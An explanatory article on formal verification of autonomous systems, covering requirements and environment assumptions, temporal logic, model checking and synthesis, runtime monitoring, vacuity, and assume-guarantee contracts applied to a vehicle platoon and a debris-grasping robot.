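# Formal assurance of autonomous systems, from requirements to reward, runtime and coordination

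## What a formal guarantee says and what it depends on

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions in response to its environment, without step-by-step human direction. Examples include driverless cars, drones, automated trading systems and self-managing telecom networks. Engineers mostly gain confidence in such systems by testing them, but each test covers only one run, and an autonomous system can meet more situations than anyone could test. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove or refute that a model of the system has a stated property, and a proof covers every run of the model.

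Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) point out in their survey, *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, that a formal guarantee applies to the model of a system, not to the actual system. The guarantee is therefore conditional, and its conditions can fail even when the proof is sound.

### The world and the machine

The usual way of setting out those conditions goes back to the 1990s and two software researchers, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave. A customer wants something to be true in the world. An engineer can only build a machine, and the machine touches the world at a narrow interface of events and states that both share. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, therefore separates three descriptions. The requirement R is a condition on the world that the customer wishes for. The specification S is a condition on the interface that the machine can bring about alone.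 The environment assumptions E describe how the world behaves whatever the machine does. The engineer's job is to show that

E, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows by logic from E and S, with no further knowledge of the world.

In Jackson's example, a customer wants a lift to stop at the right floor, but the software can only switch a motor and read sensors. Meeting the requirement therefore also depends on physical facts. A floor's sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. The software cuts the power when the sensor comes on, so the car stops a quarter of an inch low. If the car coasted 12 inches instead, the same software would still meet its specification, but the car would stop 3.75 inches too high.

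R usually has to be rewritten to obtain S, because most requirements concern things a machine can neither sense nor control. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) illustrates this with a zoo turnstile and the requirement that nobody enters without paying. The turnstile's electronics can detect a coin and a push on the barrier, but they cannot detect an entry or make anyone pay. However, a visitor must push the barrier before entering and cannot push it while it is locked, so the requirement can be rewritten as a rule about when to send the lock and unlock signals. Jackson and Zave accept a requirement as a specification only if it mentions nothing outside the interface, constrains only what the machine controls, and never refers to the future. Anything removed from R to obtain S must be covered by the assumptions about the environment in E.

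### Where the argument breaks

Mallozzi's doctoral thesis, *Designing Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2021), defines a trustworthy system as one for which this entailment holds. This definition assumes three things that a proof that E and S entail R does not establish: that R captures the real problem, that the built system behaves according to S, and that E holds in the real world.

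When people talk about bugs, they usually mean failures of S. Jackson's example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine with programming errors. He worries more about software that satisfies its specification and still leads to disaster.

An Airbus A320 landing in the rain at Warsaw in 1993 is the standard case of a false E. According to the accident report, hosted by the University of Bielefeld, the right landing gear touched down 770 metres past the runway threshold, and the wheel brakes did not respond when the pilot tried them. The spoilers and thrust reversers could not deploy until the shock absorbers in the landing gear compressed, and the left gear touched down nine seconds and 755 metres after the right. The wheel brakes depended on the wheels rotating. In *From Worlds to Machines*, his account of Jackson's work, van Lamsweerde suggests that the designers implicitly assumed that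 the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway, but on a film of water the wheels of a moving plane may not turn. The report points to a similar assumption, that a plane which has landed has both main legs pressed down.

It is not always clear which of the three has failed. Van Lamsweerde gives the example of a controller that releases a car's handbrake when the engine speeds up. The derivation from R to S is correct, but starting the air conditioner also speeds up the engine, so the handbrake can release when nobody wants to drive off. If R is "release the brake when the engine speeds up", then R misstates the need. If R is "release the brake when the driver wants to start", then R is correct, but the assumption that only the accelerator pedal raises the engine speed is false. The same fault can therefore be classed as a wrong requirement or a wrong assumption, depending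 on how high-level a goal the engineer chose as R.

### A robot in six regions

To prove anything, the engineer has to write R, S and E in a language with exact rules. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give the example of a small robot that moves between six regions, which can be pictured as a row of C0, C1 and C2 beside a row of C3, C4 and C5. At each step the robot moves left, right, up or down into a neighbouring region. An outside operator can switch a PARK signal on or off. The owner wants the robot to keep visiting C5, and to go to C0 when the signal comes on.

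A state is a complete snapshot of the model. Here it consists of the robot's region and whether the signal is on, which makes twelve states. A run is an endless sequence of states in which every step is a legal move. Its trace is the sequence of facts observed along the way, which might begin "in C0, signal on", then "in C1, signal on". A property divides traces into good and bad.

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is the most common language for such properties; Amir Pnueli introduced it for specifying programs in 1977. It takes simple facts, such as c5 for "the robot is in C5", joins them with "and", "or", "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), and adds operators for time:

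- G p: p holds now and at every later step ("globally").
- F p: p holds now or at some later step ("finally").
- X p: p holds at the next step.
- p U q: q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step until then.

So ¬c5 U c2 means that the robot passes through C2 before it enters C5, and G(c2 → X ¬c0) means that it never jumps straight from C2 to C0. The operators nest. GF c5 means that at every moment a visit to C5 still lies ahead, so the robot visits C5 infinitely often. The owner's wishes become

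GF ¬park → (GF c5 ∧ G(park → F c0))

The part before the main arrow is the environment assumption that the signal is off infinitely often. If so, the robot must keep returning to C5 and must visit C0 after every PARK signal. The robot satisfies the formula if it circles through C0, C1, C2, C5, C4 and C3 forever. It violates the formula if it only shuttles between C0 and C1, with the signal on in C0 and off in C1, because it never reaches C5.

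Suppose C4 contains an open stairwell, so the owner adds G ¬c4. This is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. If a run violates it, the robot is in C4 at some definite step, so a finite piece of the run is enough to prove the violation. GF c5 is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens or keeps happening. No finite piece of a run can violate it, because the robot could still reach C5 later. F c0, another liveness property, has no deadline, so a robot satisfies it however long it takes to answer the PARK signal. Jackson's specifications avoid this problem by requiring the machine to act "within time t", because a missed deadline can be detected in a finite run.

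### Checking, synthesising and monitoring

Model checking takes a model of the finished design and a property, and searches all the behaviours of the model for one that violates the property. Given the circling robot and G ¬c4, a model checker returns the counterexample C0, C1, C2, C5, C4. If it finds no counterexample, the property holds for every run of the model. The drawback is the size of the search. One robot has six positions, but ten robots have 6¹⁰ joint positions, about 60 million, and including signals or batteries in the model increases the number of states further. Specialists call this growth state explosion. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, identifies the labour of writing the model and the property as another drawback.

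Reactive synthesis builds a controller from the formula, without needing a finished design. It also needs to know which facts the environment controls (the signal) and which the system controls (the moves). It then treats the environment and the system as players in a game, which the system wins if the formula stays true and the environment wins if it doesn't. If the system can win whatever the environment does, the formula is realizable, and the tool returns a controller that is correct by construction. For the robot with the stairwell, one such controller moves the robot back and forth along C0, C1, C2 and C5.

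The more interesting outcome is failure. Give the PARK signal a deadline, so that the robot must be in C0 within three steps of any moment at which the signal is on:

G(park → (c0 ∨ X c0 ∨ XX c0 ∨ XXX c0))

C5 lies three moves from C0. If the signal is on at either of the two steps between leaving C0 and reaching C5, the robot has to turn back, so it needs the signal to be off for two steps in a row. An operator who repeatedly releases the button for only one step at a time satisfies the assumption GF ¬park but keeps the robot out of C5 forever, so no controller can guarantee that the robot reaches C5. If the assumption is strengthened so that the signal repeatedly stays off for, say, ten steps in a row, a controller exists again. Mallozzi notes that missing or wrong environment assumptions are a common reason for unrealizable specifications, and that several research groups have built methods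 for finding assumptions that repair them. But the repaired specification depends more heavily on E, because somebody has to make sure that operators leave the button alone for ten steps at a time.

Synthesis also takes more computation than checking. For LTL in general, the worst case is doubly exponential in the formula's length n, growing like 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ. Mallozzi gives a single exponential for GR(1), a restricted fragment of LTL, which is one reason engineers try to write their specifications in it.

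Runtime monitoring needs no model of the system. A monitor is a program that reads the trace of the running system and checks it against a property. It proves something only about the run it has seen, and it uses memory, processor time and sometimes network bandwidth. A monitor for the safety property G ¬c4 raises the alarm only when the robot enters the stairwell. Blocking the move beforehand takes runtime enforcement, where the monitor can overrule the system. A monitor for the liveness property GF c5 can never give a verdict. The advantage of monitoring is that it can check assumptions about the real world. Luckcuck calls the difference between design-time models and the world the "reality gap", and describes an autonomous car whose developers verified safe distances on a model and then had the running car watch for departures from it. If another vehicle comes closer than the model allows,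 the car goes into a safe stop. That monitor checks E, which neither model checking nor synthesis can do.

### Numbers in place of verdicts

So far, a run has been either good or bad. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, gives each run a score instead. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T, a reward function R (different from the requirement R) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, regardless of what happened before s. If the robot's wheels slip one time in ten, "right" in C1 leads to C2 with probability 0.9 and leaves the robot in C1 with probability 0.1. R(s, a, s′) is the reward the agent receives for that step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the agent looks for the policy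 with the highest expected return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where rₜ is the reward for step t. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third move is worth 0.81 at the start. Nothing in this sum corresponds to "always" or "never". If the robot receives a reward of 1 for each arrival in C5 and nothing else, the best policy is to go there and then step out and back in forever, whatever the PARK signal does.

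### True and useless

The circling robot satisfies G(park → F c0) without ever reading the PARK signal, because its route takes it through C0 anyway. The model checker's positive result is therefore not evidence that the robot responds to PARK.

Verification researchers call this vacuity: a property holds only because its condition can never arise, or because its conclusion can never fail. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, give the classic case of the first kind, a system that satisfies "an acknowledgment follows every request" by never producing a request. They also restate the earliest formal definition, by which a formula is vacuous in one of its parts if replacing that part with any other formula leaves the verdict unchanged. When the part occurs only once, it is enough to test one replacement, either "true" or "false" depending on the part's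 position in the formula. If the wire to the PARK button is cut, replacing the visit to C0 with "false" gives G(park → false), which still holds, so the visit plays no role in the verdict. For the circling robot, replacing park with "true" gives GF c0, which also holds, so the signal plays no role.

The robot's full formula has another weakness, which is that it holds whenever its assumption is false. If somebody jams the button on, GF ¬park is false, so the implication is true wherever the robot drives. The argument E, S ⊢ R has a similar weakness. If the statements in E and S contradict each other, every R follows from them, so van Lamsweerde's version of the argument explicitly requires them to be consistent.

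Gurfinkel and Chechik quote researchers at IBM in Haifa, who found that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. Checking for vacuity is practical. *LASA* (2025), on using language models to write security properties for chips, cites a bound of roughly the computation needed for model checking multiplied by the length of the formula. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers now run this check as a standard step, but no equivalent exists for the hand-written commands and test suites that check the work of AI agents.

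A vacuity check finds parts of a formula that don't affect whether it holds, but it cannot detect a missing requirement. For example, a robot that hurries to C0 on every PARK signal and then drives on without stopping passes the check, although the owner probably wanted it to stop there. The formula does not require stopping, and the model could not satisfy that requirement anyway, because its only actions are the four moves, with none for standing still.

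### Five places to look for assurance

Mallozzi's thesis applies these tools at five points in the design of an autonomous system. The first is checking the requirements for gaps and conflicts, using contracts, which pair what a component assumes with what it guarantees. The second is checking the reward function before an agent trains on it, so that the agent does not learn a misreading of the requirements. The third is monitoring execution and enforcing certain invariants, which are properties that must hold at all times. The fourth is verifying how a system coordinates with others, such as cars forming a platoon. The fifth is synthesising behaviour that is correct by construction.

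These points cover different parts of the argument. Work on requirements concerns R. Work on rewards and synthesis both concern how to get from R to what the machine actually does, though synthesis leaves less to chance. Monitoring checks whether the built system keeps to S and, if the designer sets it up to do so, whether E is true. Coordination is a hard case because each vehicle's environment includes the other vehicles, so one system's S becomes part of another system's E.

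A guarantee at one point does not automatically carry over to the next. A proof about a reward function is not a proof about the policy an agent learns from it, and the guarantee for a synthesised controller depends on the assumptions its designer gave the tool. In 2021, Mallozzi judged that techniques existed for the separate problems but that designers still lacked a "holistic design framework" that built on existing tools and gave them practical help with the whole job. The thesis ends with an attempt at such a framework for robot missions, and other researchers have since proposed their own.

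## Requirements: finding conflicts and gaps in the goals of a vehicle platoon

A platoon is a line of vehicles driving close behind one another. The followers adjust their speed and steering to radio messages from the leader, the vehicle at the front. Driving in another vehicle's slipstream saves fuel, and short gaps fit more vehicles on the road. They also leave little time to brake, so the radio, distance sensors and brakes have to work together, even if different companies make them and write their requirements separately.

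*Incremental Refinement of Goal Models with Contracts*, by Mallozzi, Nuzzo and Pelliccione, uses a platoon to demonstrate CoGoMo ("Contract-based Goal Modeling"), a tool that searches requirements for conflicts and gaps before anyone builds the system. The paper is chapter 6 of Mallozzi's thesis.

### A tree of goals

Requirements engineers often arrange requirements in a goal model, a tree with a broad goal at the top and narrower sub-goals below it. They extend the tree downwards by asking how the system could meet a goal, and upwards by asking why anyone wants it. A breakdown into sub-goals is correct if the sub-goals are consistent, meaning they do not contradict one another, and complete, meaning that meeting all of them is enough to meet the goal above. Engineers mostly judge this informally. CoGoMo writes every goal as a contract so that a program can check the breakdown.

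Suppose a follower must always stay at least 5 metres behind the vehicle ahead. Both drive at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). If both brake equally hard but the follower starts t seconds later, the gap shrinks by 25t metres. A follower that cruises 10 metres behind and starts braking within 0.2 seconds therefore stops with at least 5 metres to spare. The engineer splits the goal into three sub-goals:

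| Goal | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum gap (top goal) | Speed is at most 25 m/s; the vehicle ahead brakes no earlier than the leader's order and no harder than the follower | The gap is always at least 5 m |
| Sensing | Nothing | The gap is at least 10 m until the leader orders braking |
| Radio | The order reaches the receiver within 0.01 s | The order reaches the brakes within 0.01 s |
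| Braking | The order reaches the brakes within 0.01 s | Full braking starts within 0.2 s of the leader's order |

The radio has an assumption because it discards older messages as out of date. The top goal does not mention message delays at all.

### The algebra of contracts

A contract is a pair (A, G), where A is the set of behaviours that a component expects from its environment and G is the set of behaviours that it guarantees in return. An environment satisfies the contract if all its behaviours lie in A. A component with behaviours M satisfies it if

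M ∩ A ⊆ G

This is Jackson's argument E, S ⊢ R applied to one component, where A is the environment assumptions, M is the specification and G is the requirement.

The contract does not restrict what the component does outside A. Engineers can make this explicit by saturating the contract, which means replacing G with G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A contains every behaviour outside A. Saturation does not change which components satisfy the contract. The remaining definitions apply to saturated contracts.

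- A contract is compatible if A ≠ ∅, so at least one environment suits it.
- It is consistent if G ≠ ∅, so at least one component satisfies it.
- C₁ refines C₂ if A₁ ⊇ A₂ and G₁ ⊆ G₂. C₁ then assumes no more and guarantees no less, and can take the place of C₂.
- The composition of C₁ and C₂ describes two components working together. Its guarantee is G₁ ∩ G₂ and its assumption is (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂).
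- The conjunction of C₁ and C₂ describes one component that has to meet both contracts, each in its own situations. Its guarantee is G₁ ∩ G₂ and its assumption is A₁ ∪ A₂.

Saturation makes the consistency test easy to pass. If a guarantee contradicts itself, G is empty, but the saturated guarantee G ∪ ¬A is not empty as long as A rules anything out. CoGoMo therefore also tests feasibility, A ∩ G ≠ ∅, which requires at least one behaviour that meets both the assumption and the guarantee. A contract that fails this test can be satisfied only vacuously, as the patrol robot's formula was when somebody jammed its PARK button.

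The assumption of a composition is (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), rather than just A₁ ∩ A₂, because components often supply what their neighbours assume. For example, the brakes assume that orders reach them within 0.01 seconds, and the radio guarantees this. If an order reaches the receiver on time but reaches the brakes late, the radio has broken its guarantee. This cannot happen while both components work, so the environment does not have to rule it out. The term ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂) permits all behaviours in which a component breaks its guarantee. The only assumption left in the composition of radio and brakes is that orders reach the receiver within 0.01 seconds.

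### The missing delay

The composition of all three sub-goals gives the right guarantee, since 10 − 25 × 0.2 = 5 metres. To refine the top goal, it must also accept every environment that the top goal accepts. CoGoMo checks this with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, where the formula can combine logic and arithmetic. The solver looks for a case in which the top goal's assumptions hold but the composition's fail. If it finds none, the refinement is correct. Here it can find one, at a speed of 25 m/s and a delay of 0.0107 seconds. The top goal guarantees 5 metres in that case, but the radio discards the order to brake.

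An ordinary platoon can produce such a delay. In Mallozzi's example, a 400-byte (3,200-bit) message passes from vehicle to vehicle at 3 megabits per second, so each hop takes about 1.07 milliseconds. The message reaches the ninth follower after 9.6 milliseconds and the tenth after 10.7. Mallozzi arranges the contracts slightly differently. The top goal itself guarantees a delay of at most 10 milliseconds, the radio sub-goal sets the delay equal to position in the platoon times message length, divided by transmission rate, and CoGoMo returns the tenth follower as the counterexample.

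Propagating the missing assumption to the higher goal fixes the problem. The designer restricts the sub-goals to followers in positions below ten. CoGoMo then copies this restriction into the goal above by replacing that goal's assumption A with A ∩ A′, where A′ is the lower goal's assumption, and saturates the contract again. Mallozzi's top goal originally assumed only that the leader transmits correct data. After propagation, it also assumes that the follower's position is below ten and that the transmission rate is between 3 and 27 megabits per second.

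The refinement is now correct, but only because the top goal covers fewer situations. An engineer could choose a faster radio instead. At 27 megabits per second, the maximum for the radio standard in the example, the same formula allows 84 followers. If the limit of nine stays, the protocol for forming platoons has to stop a tenth vehicle from joining.

A contract guarantees nothing once its assumption fails. Because ¬A is part of the saturated guarantee, a tenth follower that ignores every order to brake still satisfies the repaired contract. So does a third follower that ignores them, if congestion on the radio channel makes its messages take longer than 0.01 seconds. The delay formula counts only transmission time, so it leaves out network congestion, which Mallozzi gives as an example of how an assumption about delay can fail at runtime. An engineer who wants protection against late messages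 has to specify it, for instance in a second contract that requires the follower to open the gap to 20 metres when messages arrive late. The conjunction of the two contracts then covers both on-time and late messages.

Researchers often leave such assumptions unstated. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on the control, verification and runtime assurance of systems that combine software with physical machinery. Of the subject labels they gave the assumptions, 53.8% concerned mathematical models and 8.5% concerned sensing or perception. Safety guarantees relied on perception assumptions less often than performance guarantees did, although a missed obstacle can obviously make a safety guarantee fail. Timing assumptions were also rare, but the survey left out research on real-time scheduling,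 where one would expect to find them. Li and colleagues point to a better example, a paper that proves safety only if at most k measurements go missing in every window of m, which an engineer can test on the real sensor.

### Conflicting goals

Mallozzi's platoon also has two goals for regulating speed. One requires a follower to speed up if it is slower than the leader. The other requires a follower to slow down if its gap to the vehicle ahead is smaller than the platooning distance. Suppose the platooning distance is 10 metres, the leader drives at 26 m/s, and a follower drives at 25 m/s with a gap of 8 metres. Both goals' assumptions hold, so the follower's next speed must be both above and below 25 m/s.

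If the designer composes the two goals, the feasibility test finds the conflict. The solver finds no values that satisfy the assumptions and guarantees of both goals, so it returns an unsat core, a subset of the clauses that cannot all be true together. CoGoMo traces these clauses back to the goals they came from. This shows the designer which goals conflict, which matters in a tree with hundreds of them.

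Conjunction is the more natural operation here, because the two goals concern different situations, but the same test then misses the conflict. A conjunction is feasible if it can be satisfied in at least one situation, and in many situations only one goal applies, such as when a slow follower has a large gap. CoGoMo prevents the conflict with a priority rule. It adds "and the assumption of the more important goal does not hold" to the assumption of the less important goal, so that the two goals never apply at once. In Mallozzi's solution, the follower relies on its distance sensor whenever the sensor has a reading, and otherwise matches the leader's speed.

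The designer has to choose the order of priority. The opposite order would also remove the contradiction, but a follower that is already too close would then accelerate whenever the leader drives faster.

### Requirements that pass and are still wrong

Completeness in CoGoMo means only internal completeness, which is whether the sub-goals in the tree are enough to meet its goals. Mallozzi explicitly leaves aside whether the specification contains everything that matters. No goal in the example covers another car cutting into the 10-metre gap between two followers, and the solver cannot report a hazard for which it has no variable. The problem is especially hard for autonomous systems because designers do not fully know the systems' environments and goals in advance, as *Requirement Specification, Analysis and Verification for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out.

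Consistency is weaker than realizability. A specification is consistent if at least one behaviour satisfies it, but realizable only if some controller can always satisfy it. For example, the requirement that a follower brake exactly one step before the leader is consistent, because some runs satisfy it by chance. It is not realizable, because a controller cannot know in advance when the leader will brake. CoGoMo does not test for realizability. For robot missions, *CROME*, by Mallozzi and Nuzzo, builds controllers from contracts when the specification is realizable.

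### Filling the tree from a library

CoGoMo can also extend the tree automatically by searching a library of goals for a combination that refines a given one. In Mallozzi's example, a follower needs to know the distance to the vehicle ahead with a certain precision. CoGoMo returns six components: an accelerometer, a GPS unit, a Kalman filter (which estimates a position from noisy measurements), a network link, a radar and a sensor-fusion unit. Assumptions that other components in the combination satisfy drop out of the composed assumption. The Kalman filter, for example, assumes the outputs of the accelerometer and the GPS unit, which are both included. The remaining assumptions, including the GPS, radar and network signals, propagate up to the root of the tree, so reusing a component adds to the top goal's assumptions.

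The search first finds goals whose guarantees imply the required guarantee, then goals whose guarantees supply the assumptions of those already chosen. At each step it picks the option with the lowest penalty, which grows with the number of clauses in the assumptions. Finding the combination with the lowest penalty overall could take time exponential in the size of the library. The step-by-step search avoids this but can miss that combination.

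The chapter's numerical validation tests the speed of this search. Mallozzi generated random libraries of 100 to 1,000 goals, with 4 to 24 propositions per contract, and ran the search with 100 different input goals for each of 50 configurations. The average time per returned goal ranged from 0.49 seconds for the smallest and simplest library to 94.13 seconds for the largest and most complex. At the slowest rate, an answer with six goals would take more than nine minutes. The time grew roughly in proportion to the size of the library. The contracts were random and used true-or-false propositions, so the experiment does not measure how many real mistakes CoGoMo finds or show whether engineers can write their requirements in the form it needs.

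### Computing the contract of a whole system

With CoGoMo, the designer had to come up with the limit of nine followers, and the tool only passed it upwards. Pacti, a later open-source tool, can derive such limits (Incer, Badithela, Mallozzi and colleagues, 2023, *Pacti*). The exact formula for a composition is usually longer than the contracts being composed, and it includes the internal signals between the components, which Pacti eliminates. Suppose one component assumes that its input i is at most 2 and guarantees an output o no larger than i. It feeds a second component, which assumes that o is at most 1 and guarantees a final output no larger than o. Pacti returns a contract for the pair that assumes i ≤ 1 and guarantees a final output no larger than i. At a fixed transmission rate, the same kind of step would turn the platoon's maximum delay into a maximum number of followers.

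Pacti also computes the quotient, which is the contract of a missing component, given the contracts of the whole system and of the parts that already exist. Incer and colleagues use it to find out how good a self-driving car's pedestrian detector has to be. The car must satisfy a safety property at a crosswalk with probability at least 0.99(1 − 0.1x), where the distance x lies between 1 and 10. The controller guarantees a probability of at least 1.58p − 0.622 if the detector recognises a fraction p of pedestrians, for p of at least 0.6. Setting the second expression equal to or above the first and solving for p gives

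p ≥ 1.02 − 0.063x

At x = 1, the detector has to recognise about 96% of pedestrians. A supplier can test this on images without knowing anything about the controller.

A composed contract can be too pessimistic, because each component's contract allows for its own worst case, and the worst cases may never coincide. For a digital filter, Pacti calculated a maximum error of 0.769, whereas trying every combination of inputs gave 0.688. The 2023 version of Pacti handled only linear inequalities. It also returned an error when two components fed each other signals and both had assumptions about those signals, although such feedback is common in control systems.

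Other researchers have since applied Pacti to practical problems. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) uses it to check whether a set of subsystem contracts is a valid breakdown of the system's contract. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses it to look for faulty components. A composed contract holds when every component meets its own, so if its guarantee fails while its assumption holds, at least one component is faulty.

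Neither CoGoMo nor early Pacti could express "always" or "eventually". Tools such as OCRA and AGREE could check contracts in temporal logic, but the designer had to supply the contract for the whole system. Narter, Zhao and Incer extended Pacti to GR(1), a restricted fragment of LTL for which synthesis takes less computation, in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (2026). They tried it on an emergency-braking system with a supervisor that issues speed commands, a vehicle that follows them to within 0.5 m/s, and a component that predicts the distance to an obstacle one second ahead. The system raises a warning when an obstacle is within 15 metres.

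Composing the supervisor with the vehicle produced a new assumption, found in neither contract, that the obstacle is at least 20 metres away when there is no warning. Without a warning, the supervisor may command a speed as low as a tenth of the distance, for example 1.8 m/s at 18 metres, but the vehicle in its moving mode accepts only commands of at least 2 m/s. The new assumption rules out every distance between 15 and 20 metres. However, under the composed contract, a car 20 metres from an obstacle is still at least 15.5 metres away a second later, so a car approaching a stationary obstacle cannot skip that range. Propagating the assumption would make the proof valid but leave the guarantee nearly useless, so it would be better to change the supervisor or the vehicle.

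For the braking example, Pacti took a median of 0.93 seconds to compute the system's contract and a quotient. Its running time rises steeply with the number of signals it must eliminate. In one family of true-or-false problems, eliminating six variables took 27 seconds and eliminating eight took more than ten minutes. The results are safe but often stricter than necessary. Narter and colleagues found no wrong answers in tests on small random problems, but on the non-trivial ones, the method for deriving assumptions gave the exact answer only 35.3% of the time, and the method for deriving guarantees did so 78.6% of the time.

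### Contracts that hold with a probability

The contracts so far either hold or fail, which suits a brake better than a machine-learning camera that is sometimes wrong. In *Reasoning with Deep Contracts*, Nuzzo (2024) writes that existing contract frameworks capture uncertainty poorly, which often leads to an over-designed system or a problem too large to compute. One response is to attach a probability to each contract. If the platoon's sensing, radio and braking each meet their contracts in 99% of runs, all three do so in at least 97%, even if their failures are related, because the share of runs with any failure is at most the sum of the three 1% failure rates.

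Testing is the obvious source for the probabilities. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) listed as an open question whether there is a sound way to extend testing from single properties to contracts. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines simulated tests with machine-checked proofs and manufacturers' guarantees, and tracks which evidence supports which conclusion.

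Vin and colleagues' main example is a car that must keep a minimum distance from the car in front in a required percentage of cases. The following car measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar's manufacturer guarantees that the radar is accurate if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees that the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. If both conditions hold, two of the three readings are accurate, and the median cannot be further off than the worse of those two. A proof therefore covers a wide car in clear weather, and the developers can use all their simulated tests for the remaining conditions. In this case study and another with a drone, Vin and colleagues obtained stronger guarantees than by testing the whole system with the same amount of computation.

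They consider only finite runs and assume that the manufacturers' guarantees hold. The final percentage also depends on how often each kind of situation occurs in the simulation. If snow is more common on real roads than in the simulation, the car will more often have to rely on a laser without a guarantee, and the percentage may be too high.

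## Requirements: from English sentences to tests on a debris-grasping robot

Tools such as CoGoMo and Pacti start from goals already written in logic. Engineers usually start from English sentences, and a mistake in translating them carries over into every later check. *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) takes a set of requirements from English to formulas, proofs and tests on a physical robot.

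The robot is meant to catch spent rocket stages in orbit. A service vehicle carries a camera, an arm and a two-fingered gripper. The camera produces a point cloud, a set of 3D points on the surfaces in view. One program filters the cloud, another picks the best place to grip the rocket's nozzle, and a controller moves the arm there, closes the gripper and pulls the target closer.

The software was almost finished when the verification began. Farrell and colleagues first described the system in AADL, a language for listing hardware and software components and the data that pass between them. They split the code that both filtered the image and searched for grasps into two components, which let them assign requirements to each. They wrote two requirements for the whole system: it must grasp the target at the best point and draw it closer, and it must not collide with the target. They then derived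 18 more detailed requirements from these two.

### From English to a formula

To formalise the requirements, they used FRET, a free tool from NASA. The user writes each requirement in FRETish, a restricted form of English, and FRET translates it into temporal logic. NASA slides give the example "In cruising mode, the autopilot shall always satisfy if altitude_hold then maintain_altitude". Apart from the word "shall", a FRETish sentence has five fields:

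| Field | Purpose | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope (optional) | The mode in which the requirement applies | In cruising mode |
| Condition (optional) | The event that triggers it | None |
| Component | The part of the system that must comply | The autopilot |
| Timing (optional) | When the response must hold | Always |
| Response | What must be true | If altitude_hold then maintain_altitude |

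FRET turns this into H(cruising → (altitude_hold → maintain_altitude)). H ("historically") is the past-time counterpart of G and means "at every step so far". The scope, condition and timing determine the formula's template, and the rest of the sentence fills it in. As Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues explain in *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, the developers prepared these templates in advance and tested them on example traces, comparing each formula's result with the one required by the meaning of the FRETish sentence. The translation from FRETish to logic is therefore fairly safe, but translating the English into FRETish is up to the user.

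One of the 20 requirements, R1.3.2, is "The point cloud shall not be empty." In FRETish it became "Camera shall satisfy length(p) > 0", where p is the point cloud. This version has a component and a response but no scope, condition or timing. FRET assumes "eventually" when the timing is missing, so the formula is F(length(p) > 0). The formula holds even if the camera delivers one non-empty point cloud and then only empty ones.

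### From the formula to a proof and a monitor

Farrell and colleagues used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to model the two software components that choose the grasp. For each method, the programmer states what it requires of its inputs and what it ensures about its outputs, like the assumptions and guarantees of a contract. A theorem prover then tries to show that the outputs meet the guarantees whenever the inputs meet the requirements.

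In Dafny, R1.3.2 became an assumption. The filtering method requires 0 < p.Length, meaning that the camera has delivered at least one point. The method that searches for grasps also requires a non-empty cloud, so the prover has to show that the filter never removes every point. An ordinary filter could remove them all, because its first step separates the nozzle from the background by discarding all points beyond a certain depth, and every point might lie beyond that depth. Farrell and colleagues added a branch that returns a copy of the unfiltered cloud when this happens. The proof then succeeds, but the robot may search for a grasp in a cloud that contains only background.

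The monitor for R1.3.2 checks the camera, which the Dafny model leaves out. Farrell and colleagues used ROSMonitoring, a tool that intercepts the messages between a robot's components and compares them with a property. The property here is H ¬empty. While the point clouds contain points, the monitor's verdict is "satisfied so far". The first empty cloud permanently changes the verdict to "violated". If the run ends without one, the verdict becomes "satisfied".

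The monitor therefore checks "always", whereas the FRETish sentence means "eventually". *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) reports that 17 of the 20 requirements have "eventually" or no timing at all, and that the team constructed the monitors by hand. Doing this by hand repaired some serious errors. For example, R2.3 says that the gripper must apply a force of 180 newtons once it has made contact with the target. The FRETish version has no timing, so its formula is F(captured → force = 180). This formula is already true at the first step, because the arm has not captured anything yet, so a monitor that followed it literally would accept any grip.

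Other changes of meaning are in the responses themselves:

| English requirement | FRETish response | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The software generates several candidate grasps | length(grasps) ≥ 0 | The length of a list is never negative, so the property cannot fail |
| The grasp is at least 1 cm from the nozzle's edge | offset = 1 | A minimum has become an exact value |
| The gripper touches the target only at the chosen point | always contactpoint = chosen point | The gripper must touch the target at all times, even before the arm arrives |

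The candidate-grasp requirement is vacuous. The Dafny model is stricter because its method for selecting the best grasp requires at least one candidate, but this is still weaker than requiring "several".

FRET can record that one requirement is the parent of another, but it does not check whether meeting the children is enough to meet the parent. CoGoMo does check this. One child of "do not collide" is that the vehicle and the target never have the same position, but two large objects touch long before their positions coincide.

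### What the proofs and monitors covered

Dafny automatically proved all its obligations, which covered five requirements about the filtered cloud and the choice of grasp. The monitors covered eight requirements, including the one on the filtered cloud that Dafny had already proved.

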